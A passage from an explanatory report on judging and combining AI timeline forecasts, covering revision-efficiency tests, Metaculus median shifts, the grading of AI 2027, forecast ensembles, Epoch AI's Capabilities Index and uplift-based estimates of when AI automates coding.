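The size of the shocks is also a problem, because in the cost data, technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost changed by an average of 0.84 a year on the logarithmic scale. Training compute that grows fivefold a year changes by 1.6 on the same scale, almost twice as much, so estimating σ for compute from these technologies would mean extrapolating well beyond them.

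A random walk may also be the wrong model for a series of records. The latest price of a transistor is a sensible starting point for forecasting next year's price, but each point in a compute series is a different AI system, and an unusually large one doesn't necessarily raise the level to expect from later systems. AlphaGo Zero, for example, lay far above OpenAI's 2018 trend line.

A fair back-test uses the data as they stood when the forecast was made. Cole (1969), in *Data Errors and Forecasting Accuracy*, noted that most economic statistics contain measurement errors, but that researchers had made little effort to find out how much these add to forecast errors. Data errors could contribute a lot to errors in AI forecasts. In January 2026, METR more than halved its estimate of an early GPT-4's time horizon, so a back-test that starts from the new figure uses information nobody had before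 then.

### Revisions that predict later revisions

Revisions can show that a forecaster is slow to use information before anyone knows the outcome. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, looked at successive forecasts of the same event. If a forecaster uses all the available information, only news can change the forecast, and nobody can predict news. Past revisions should therefore be no help in predicting the next one. To test this, fit

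revision(k) = a + b · revision(k − 1) + error

An efficient forecaster has a b of zero, meaning that one revision doesn't help predict the next. Suppose news arrives that should raise a forecast of economic growth by one percentage point. A prompt forecaster makes the whole change immediately, while a cautious one raises the forecast by 0.5 points, then 0.25, then 0.125, closing half of the remaining gap each month. Each of the cautious forecaster's revisions is half the one before, so b is 0.5, and anyone who noticed the pattern could produce a better forecast. A negative b suggests overreaction, because the forecaster keeps reversing part of the previous revision.

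Nordhaus applied tests of this kind to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions. An earlier paper, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, also found that forecasters took in new information slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes.

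A forecaster who changes a date every month can still be efficient if each change responds to something unexpected. Never changing the date may be a sign of ignoring evidence. Large revisions are also fine, provided the next revision is equally likely to move the date earlier or later.

The test needs many revisions. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of British inflation, used about 23 monthly forecasts for each of seven events. In *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) recommends pooling several events when there are few forecasts of each. Pooling probably helps less with AI milestones, because one impressive AI model can move the forecasts for all of them at once. The AI Futures Project has changed its dates too few times for the test, and some of the changes came with a new milestone or a new forecasting model.

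### Why the Metaculus median moved later

Anthony (2020) asked users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The system has to pass a fixed list of tests. About 1,800 people have given forecasts. The table shows how the forecast changed across six copies of Metaculus' pages. The last column gives the probability that such a system arrives by 5 June 2030, calculated from the published quartiles.

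| Date of copy | Median date of arrival | Change from previous copy | Probability by 5 June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | just over 75% |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 13 days earlier | 75% |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 181 days later | not available |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 250 days later | about 63% |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 61 days later | not available |
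| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 355 days earlier | over 75% |

In the 329 days between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved 492 days later. The median date of an event that hasn't happened can move later without anyone having made a mistake, so the shift alone doesn't show that the forecasters had been too optimistic. For example, the median decay date of a radioactive atom with a half-life of two years is always two years away. That date moves one day later for every day the atom survives, even though nobody has learned anything new about atoms.

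The median can even move later by more than one day for each day that passes if the forecast has a long tail of late dates. In August 2025, Metaculus gave a lower quartile of 9 January 2026 and an upper quartile of 5 June 2030, with the upper quartile much further from the median than the lower. Interpolating between these dates puts about 36 per cent of the probability before 26 July 2026. If no such system has arrived by then, the remaining 64 per cent is scaled up to 100, and the new median is the date by which the original forecast reached 68 per cent, in mid-2029. The passage of time alone could therefore have moved the median by more than two years, whereas it actually moved by 16 months.

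That calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because some forecasters leave probability on dates that have already passed. In the October 2026 copy, Metaculus gave a lower quartile of 23 September, more than a month in the past. Those forecasters may not have updated, or may have thought an existing system would turn out to qualify.

The probability of arrival by a fixed date is a better series to track. It also falls as time passes without an arrival, but for an efficient forecaster the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, balance exactly. In August 2025 the probability of arrival by June 2030 was 75 per cent. By the same interpolation, the system had a 34 per cent chance of arriving by 20 June 2026, which would raise the figure to 100 per cent, and a 66 per cent chance of not arriving by then, which would lower it to about 62 per cent. The weighted average of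 these two outcomes is 75 per cent, the same as the original forecast.

No such system had arrived by June 2026, and the quartiles Metaculus published at that time imply a probability of about 63 per cent. The August 2025 forecast implied almost exactly the same figure, assuming no arrival by June and no other news, although an interpolation this rough could match partly by luck. By October 2026 the probability was higher than in August 2025, but the median date was still 137 days later. Someone tracking only the median would have thought the forecasters had become less optimistic over those 14 months.

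Forecasts on Metaculus' separate question about "general AI", a harder target, are also evidence against growing pessimism. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median date moved four months earlier, from June to February 2033, while the median for weakly general AI moved eight months later. By late October 2026, the median for general AI was November 2030.

Five revisions at unequal intervals are far too few for Nordhaus's test. Following only questions that are still open would also bias the test, because it leaves out cases where the event has already happened. The test was designed for averages, and other summaries of a forecast can behave differently. *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2024) shows that it doesn't work for forecasts of variance. After three moves in a row towards later dates, someone might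 have predicted a fourth in July 2026, but the next copy had the largest move of all in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra came out between those two copies and is a plausible cause, though the figures alone can't confirm it.

### Grading AI 2027

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with what happened. They graded each quantity by how fast it moved relative to the scenario, so 100 per cent means it matched the scenario's pace and 50 per cent means it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, and in July they raised it to about 75 per cent.

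| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025, from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon, against the model's central path to 2027 | | 1.04 times the pace |
| 80 per cent time horizon, against the graph on the website | | 0.66 times the pace |

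The last two rows grade the same METR results and differ only because of the error in the published graph. The overall figure also depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a higher figure, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, because seven of them concern compute, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because they consider compute less informative than direct measures of capability. This is reasonable, but a critic or a supporter could choose the weighting that suits them.

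The poor grade for AI's effect on research speed reflects a revised starting point more than slow progress. When the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The group later told a reader that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the old one for early 2025. This measure remains very uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's August update, cites estimates of how much AI speeds up coding that range from 1.04-fold in a METR study to fourfold in a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

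Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, but these predictions are weaker evidence. They admit that one long passage was already true when they published it. A reader pointed out that another passage, about companies updating their models "frequently", never specified how often.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the grade to make a new forecast. The scenario has AI taking over its own development during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the grade of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The later figure of 75 per cent gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. The calculation assumes that one average pace will continue for years, so it is another single-source extrapolation. They moved the first range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in compute and research staff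 to slow.

Some of the scenario's figures for 2026 can already be checked. It had the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue that year, and Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October. A path consistent with the scenario puts the 80 per cent time horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In November, METR reported only about one working week for GPT-6 Astra, presumably for the 50 per cent horizon, which is longer than the 80 per cent one. Revenue is again ahead of the scenario, while capability on this measure is behind.

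### Other graded forecasts

Like AI 2027, the forecasters Epoch AI followed through 2025 were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI did not think forecasters as a group should change their views much because of the benchmark scores, but it thought individuals might have more to learn, since those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But forecasters can also expect human-level AI to come late because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it, and they would have little reason to change their dates after a surprising score.

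Results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters, point the other way. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) asked the panel the same question about AI's impact by 2040 as nine months earlier, and both groups now expected a larger impact. Because the target stayed the same, this is the kind of revision Nordhaus's test requires, but one revision can't show whether the panel reacted too slowly. Several more in the same direction would suggest that it did.

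Public predictions by individuals are often hard to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens and judges whether each came true. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. The collection rates this "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Another person gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, in 2025. No model did, and the collection marks the prediction as false, but a single failure doesn't refute a 60 per cent forecast. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). This forecast scores 0.36, where 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Judging how good a forecaster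 is requires the average score over many forecasts.

### Keeping a revision log

Back-tests and tests of revisions depend on records that forecasters often don't keep. A revision log needs one line for each change. The example below uses revisions to AI estimates and forecasts from 2025 and 2026.

| Date of change | Quantity and its definition | Data vintage | Old value | New value | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
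| November 2025 | Share of US firms using AI | First survey with the new question | 10% | 17% | New definition |
| January 2026 | GPT-5's 50 per cent time horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | Mostly new tasks |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent time horizon | Time Horizon 1.1, refitted | about 14.5 hours | 12 hours | Corrected mistake |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's annualised revenue, by its own accounting | Corrected press report | $70 billion | $50 billion | Corrected mistake: wrong accounting method |
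| October 2026 | Median date for weakly general AI | Metaculus copy of 26 October | August 2028 | September 2027 | Not recorded |

The cause of each revision is the most useful column in a forecast log and the easiest to get wrong. If several things changed at once, the forecaster should apply the changes one at a time and record the effect of each, as Lifland and Jurkovic did in May 2025. The log should also give the order of the changes, which can affect the individual figures when inputs interact. A revision to a crowd forecast like Metaculus's has no single cause to record, but users of the forecast could note which events came before a large move.

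For a date forecast, the log should include the median and the probability that the event will happen by each of two or three fixed dates. Forecasters should also add an entry at regular intervals even if the forecast hasn't changed. Otherwise nobody can tell whether they reconsidered the forecast and kept it or forgot about it, and Nordhaus's test requires revisions of zero as well as changes. Old entries should stay in the log even when they are embarrassing.

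Few AI forecasters keep records this complete, though the AI Futures Project comes fairly close. In January 2026 it published a post on how its forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*, to correct what it called common misunderstandings.

A forecaster can also write down in advance what would change the forecast, which makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result later. Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers for governments, and suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research.

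## Combining forecasts and data sources

A forecaster with several forecasts of the same quantity can combine them in a simple or weighted average, called an ensemble, instead of choosing one. The ensemble can be more accurate than the individual forecasts because their errors differ and some cancel out. Forecasters have plenty of AI forecasts to combine, but many rely on the same few data sources.

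### Why averaging reduces error

Bates and Granger gave the standard account in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the result could have a smaller mean squared error than either set.

Suppose each of n forecasts has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors then has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

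variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table shows this variance in multiples of σ².

| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Averaging five independent forecasts cuts the variance by 80 per cent compared with a single forecast. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five cuts it by only 16 per cent, about as much as 1.2 independent forecasts would. Adding another fifteen hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation and σ² is the variance of a single forecast. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasts share, so if every forecast is two years too early, the average is too.

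In the small example of Anthropic's revenue, five growth rates gave forecast run rates for 31 October 2026 of $26 billion, $46 billion, $61 billion (twice) and $350 billion. The actual figure was $81 billion. Averaging the logarithms, which suits a quantity that grows exponentially, gives $69 billion, which is 15 per cent too low but closer than any of the five. An ordinary average gives $109 billion because the $350 billion forecast dominates it. Without that forecast, the logarithmic average drops to $46 billion, so the improvement came entirely from one large overestimate that offset four underestimates.

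When forecasts are all too high or all too low, their average is less accurate than the best of them. METR's two growth rates from 2025 implied time horizons of 3.2 and 10.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The geometric mean of the two is 5.9 hours, about half METR's estimate of 12 hours.

### Evidence from fields with many results

Two large tests outside AI had enough outcomes to compare ensembles with individual forecasts. In *The M4 Competition* (2020), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared 61 methods on 100,000 time series, many of them from business and economics. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, beat all six entries that used only machine learning.

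The competition's winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, was nearly 10 per cent more accurate than the simple-average benchmark, so a good single design can beat a simple average. The runner-up combined forecasts using unequal weights, which an algorithm had learned from the competition's huge collection of series.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested ensembles in real time. In 2020 it collected forecasts from more than 90 research groups and combined them every week, at first by taking the mean and later the median, which a few extreme forecasts can't distort. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the ensemble with 27 models whose teams had submitted forecasts regularly. Only two thirds of those models beat a naive baseline. The ensemble was the most consistently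 accurate forecast of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) found that ensembles outperformed other approaches. But while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the forecasts' 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. The models had access to much the same case reports, so they presumably missed the same turning points. AI forecasters have a similar problem if a new training method suddenly changes the rate of progress.

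### Why equal weights are hard to beat

It seems wasteful to give a good forecaster and a mediocre one the same weight. For two forecasts, Bates and Granger derived the weight on the first that minimises the variance:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 73 and 27 per cent, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.97. Equal weights give 0.99, so using the best weights instead would improve the forecast very little.

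The potential loss is larger, because the forecaster has to estimate the standard deviations from past errors. With ten past errors, each estimate is typically off by about a quarter. If the forecaster estimates the second standard deviation as 1.3 instead of 1.1, the formula gives weights of 107 and minus 7 per cent. The true variance of the combined forecast's error is then 1.02, which is worse than with equal weights and slightly worse than with the first forecast alone.

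Equal weights are a poor choice when one forecast is clearly worse. If the second standard deviation were 2, the equal average would have about twice the variance of the better forecast. But forecasters need many past results, like those the M4 runner-up had, to learn useful weights. Nobody has a comparable record for the arrival of human-level AI.

### How independent AI forecasts are

Sarma and colleagues put more trust in the move towards earlier dates because several methods share it. How much trust that agreement adds depends on whether the methods are independent, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a method's forecast has an 80 per cent chance of moving earlier if AI is progressing faster than people thought, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. One such move doubles the odds of faster progress. Three independent moves multiply the odds by eight, which would raise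 a probability of 50 per cent to 89 per cent. If all three methods respond to the same piece of evidence, the odds only double, and the probability rises to 67 per cent.

The organisations METR and Epoch AI supply much of the evidence in recent forecasts, and some of the connections between sources are indirect. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic adapted its code for its own use. Anthropic's version covers about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, though most of the benchmarks are internal. The website Globaia reports that METR then used this version in an assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

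| Forecast or estimate | Data from METR | Data from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 simulation | Time horizons | |
| Crox's rerun of Davidson's model | | Growth in compute and algorithmic progress |
| *Takeoff Speeds Update* | | The same growth figures |
| Tadepalli's acceleration model | Growth of time horizons | |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Time horizons, and a study of coding speed | Capabilities Index |
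| METR's assessment of Anthropic | METR's own work | Capabilities Index, through Anthropic's version |

A change at one of these organisations can therefore move several forecasts at once. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's new set of tasks and three newly measured AI models among its reasons for moving Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians earlier. Forecasts can also share a mistaken assumption. Cotra and Davidson both assumed 1.3-fold algorithmic progress a year, so averaging their forecasts would have preserved the error.

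The argument about agreement still has some merit. The 2023 survey, whose median date moved 13 years earlier, was conducted before METR had published any time horizons, and it covered far more people than the small group who build timeline models. The methods can also move together for a good reason, since experts and traders are both right to respond when an AI company releases a much better model, although the release is still one piece of evidence.

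The methods agree more on the direction than on the date. Sarma and colleagues give a median of 2047 for the survey, about 2033 for Metaculus in early 2026 and around 2030 for compute-based models with updated inputs. Some of that gap comes from definitions, since Metaculus needs criteria that people can check, which usually makes the target narrower and easier to reach.

Two of the review's other signs of agreement add little. One is the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies spend on AI infrastructure each year. The review itself notes that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, and that some may spend mainly because they fear falling behind a competitor. The other is a European policy assessment that put the plausible arrival of human-level AI between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. The assessment examined the same evidence as the review, and RAND published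 both, although the review calls the assessment independent.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

Another approach is to combine the data before making a forecast. The index covers 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI relates an AI model's expected score on a benchmark to three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when C equals D. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

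The method doesn't require any AI model to have been tested on every benchmark. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and extend the series beyond the point where the best models get nearly everything right on the older benchmarks.

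Ho and colleagues also ran a modest test of whether merging benchmarks helps. They related merged capability scores to METR's time horizons for about 60 per cent of the models that had both, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The merged score explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for 18 individual benchmarks. Six of those benchmarks did better than the merged score, but each of the six had at most 13 models in common with METR's data.

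Extending the index into the future is again a single-source extrapolation. On the paper's original scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), and GPT-5 stood at about 2.6. Ho and colleagues extended this straight line to about 4.4 units in October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the conversion is exponential:

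time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

The 17-week figure is also hard to reproduce. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week.

Ho and colleagues tested the method by fitting a line to data available in September 2024. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult starting date, just as OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models.

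### Did progress speed up in 2024?

When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the best models' scores, the bend fell in April 2024, and the slope after it was 1.95 times the slope before. That was just short of the twofold increase they required to count as an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average.

Later work strengthened the case that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the index, on its current scale, grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40 per cent in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves on data held back from the fit and found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures: the index, METR's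 horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The three results are not independent, because the measures cover many of the same AI models and the index closely tracks the horizons.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fit those three measures best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. A sudden jump in September 2024 could also explain why a single bent line turned upwards in April, since a continuous line can't jump and has to start rising beforehand. If a new type of AI model caused the change, there is no reason in the data to expect the rate itself to keep increasing.

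Past index values can change as Epoch AI adds results. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, scored 153.99 in one edition and 153.06 in the September 2026 edition. At 14 points a year, the difference is about 24 days of progress. The uncertainty within one edition is larger. Claude Fable 5, the most capable model on the September trend line, had a 90 per cent interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which spans about five and a half months of progress. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and calculates every other score relative to these two, so scores far from the fixed points tend to be less certain.

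The method of calculating the index has also changed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 4 November 2026 on moving the index to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty. A forecaster comparing editions from before and after that date should record which method produced each score.

The index depends less on any one benchmark, but it still produces one trend. Errors that most benchmarks share, such as unrealistic tasks, remain in the merged score. The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number also hides differences between AI models. Several Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their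 overall score predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests more than text.

### Three routes to one date

The AI Futures Project tried to reduce its dependence on time horizons in its August 2026 update. It now has three ways of estimating how capable AI must become to count as an automated coder, the first milestone in its model. One uses METR's time horizons, as before. Another uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the third uses the leading AI company's revenue.

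The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed, U − 1, grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months, the wait is

T = D · log2((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The table changes one estimate at a time and counts from mid-August 2026.

| Input | Wait | Automated coder |
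|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The target matters much less than it did with time horizons, where two forecasters' requirements differed by a factor of 80. The current speed-up matters more, and nobody knows it well. Kokotajlo treats METR's figure of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their own speed-up at 4.

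The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift was 1.25 for one model and 4 for another seven months later, which implies a doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the second model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far above the trend in capability. But the 1.25 is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change in the group surveyed or the statistic used. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

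The AI Futures Project modeled revenue as an exponential function of the Capabilities Index. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue to grow more slowly than this, so they used five- to sevenfold growth a year. They then had to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first developed an automated coder.

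Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods, with the most on uplift, and the program combined the results as a mixture, drawing each simulated date from one of the methods. Suppose three methods give the same central date, each with a standard deviation of three years. Averaging their dates as if they were independent would reduce the standard deviation to 1.7 years, but in a mixture it stays at three. If the central dates differed, the mixture's standard deviation would be larger. A mixture is safer when the methods may share errors, because their agreement doesn't reduce the standard deviation.

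The three methods gave quite similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", and became slightly more confident in the result. The agreement is encouraging because a large error in one set of inputs would probably have produced an outlier. But all three methods use the same model of how AI capability will grow. If computing power grows more slowly than in this model, all three dates will be too early. The same three people also chose the inputs. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own values for that method.

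Combining the three methods did not remove the need to judge errors in the shared model. Its output for Halstead was a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought these figures too confident and lowered them to 60 and 80 per cent.

Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and its data, but a reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* observed that their dates for a later milestone were no closer than before. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Another reader preferred a group to keep a variety of views without pressure to conform. The second reader has a point about ensembles, because forecasters who adjust their dates to match each other make their errors more correlated without adding information.

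### When to keep sources apart

Averaging forecasts makes sense only if they concern the same quantity. The three surveys put American AI use at 18, 41 and 78 per cent. Their average is 46 per cent, but that is not the share of firms, workers or jobs. A reader learns more from the three figures side by side, each with its definition.

Forecast dates can be combined only when they refer to the same stage of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, but averaging their dates gives 2037 or 2038, which answers neither question. The review distinguishes three stages: when a capability first exists, when it is used in widely available products, and when it has measurable effects on society.

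Averaging forecasts can hide an important disagreement, even when the forecasters share an exact definition. In a 2025 survey, one quarter of experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. A government preparing for either outcome needs to know about both groups. More discussion may not settle such differences. In a forecasting tournament on existential risk, experts and practised forecasters still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured debate. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that decision-makers examine the view of technological change behind each forecast instead of simply averaging the forecasts.
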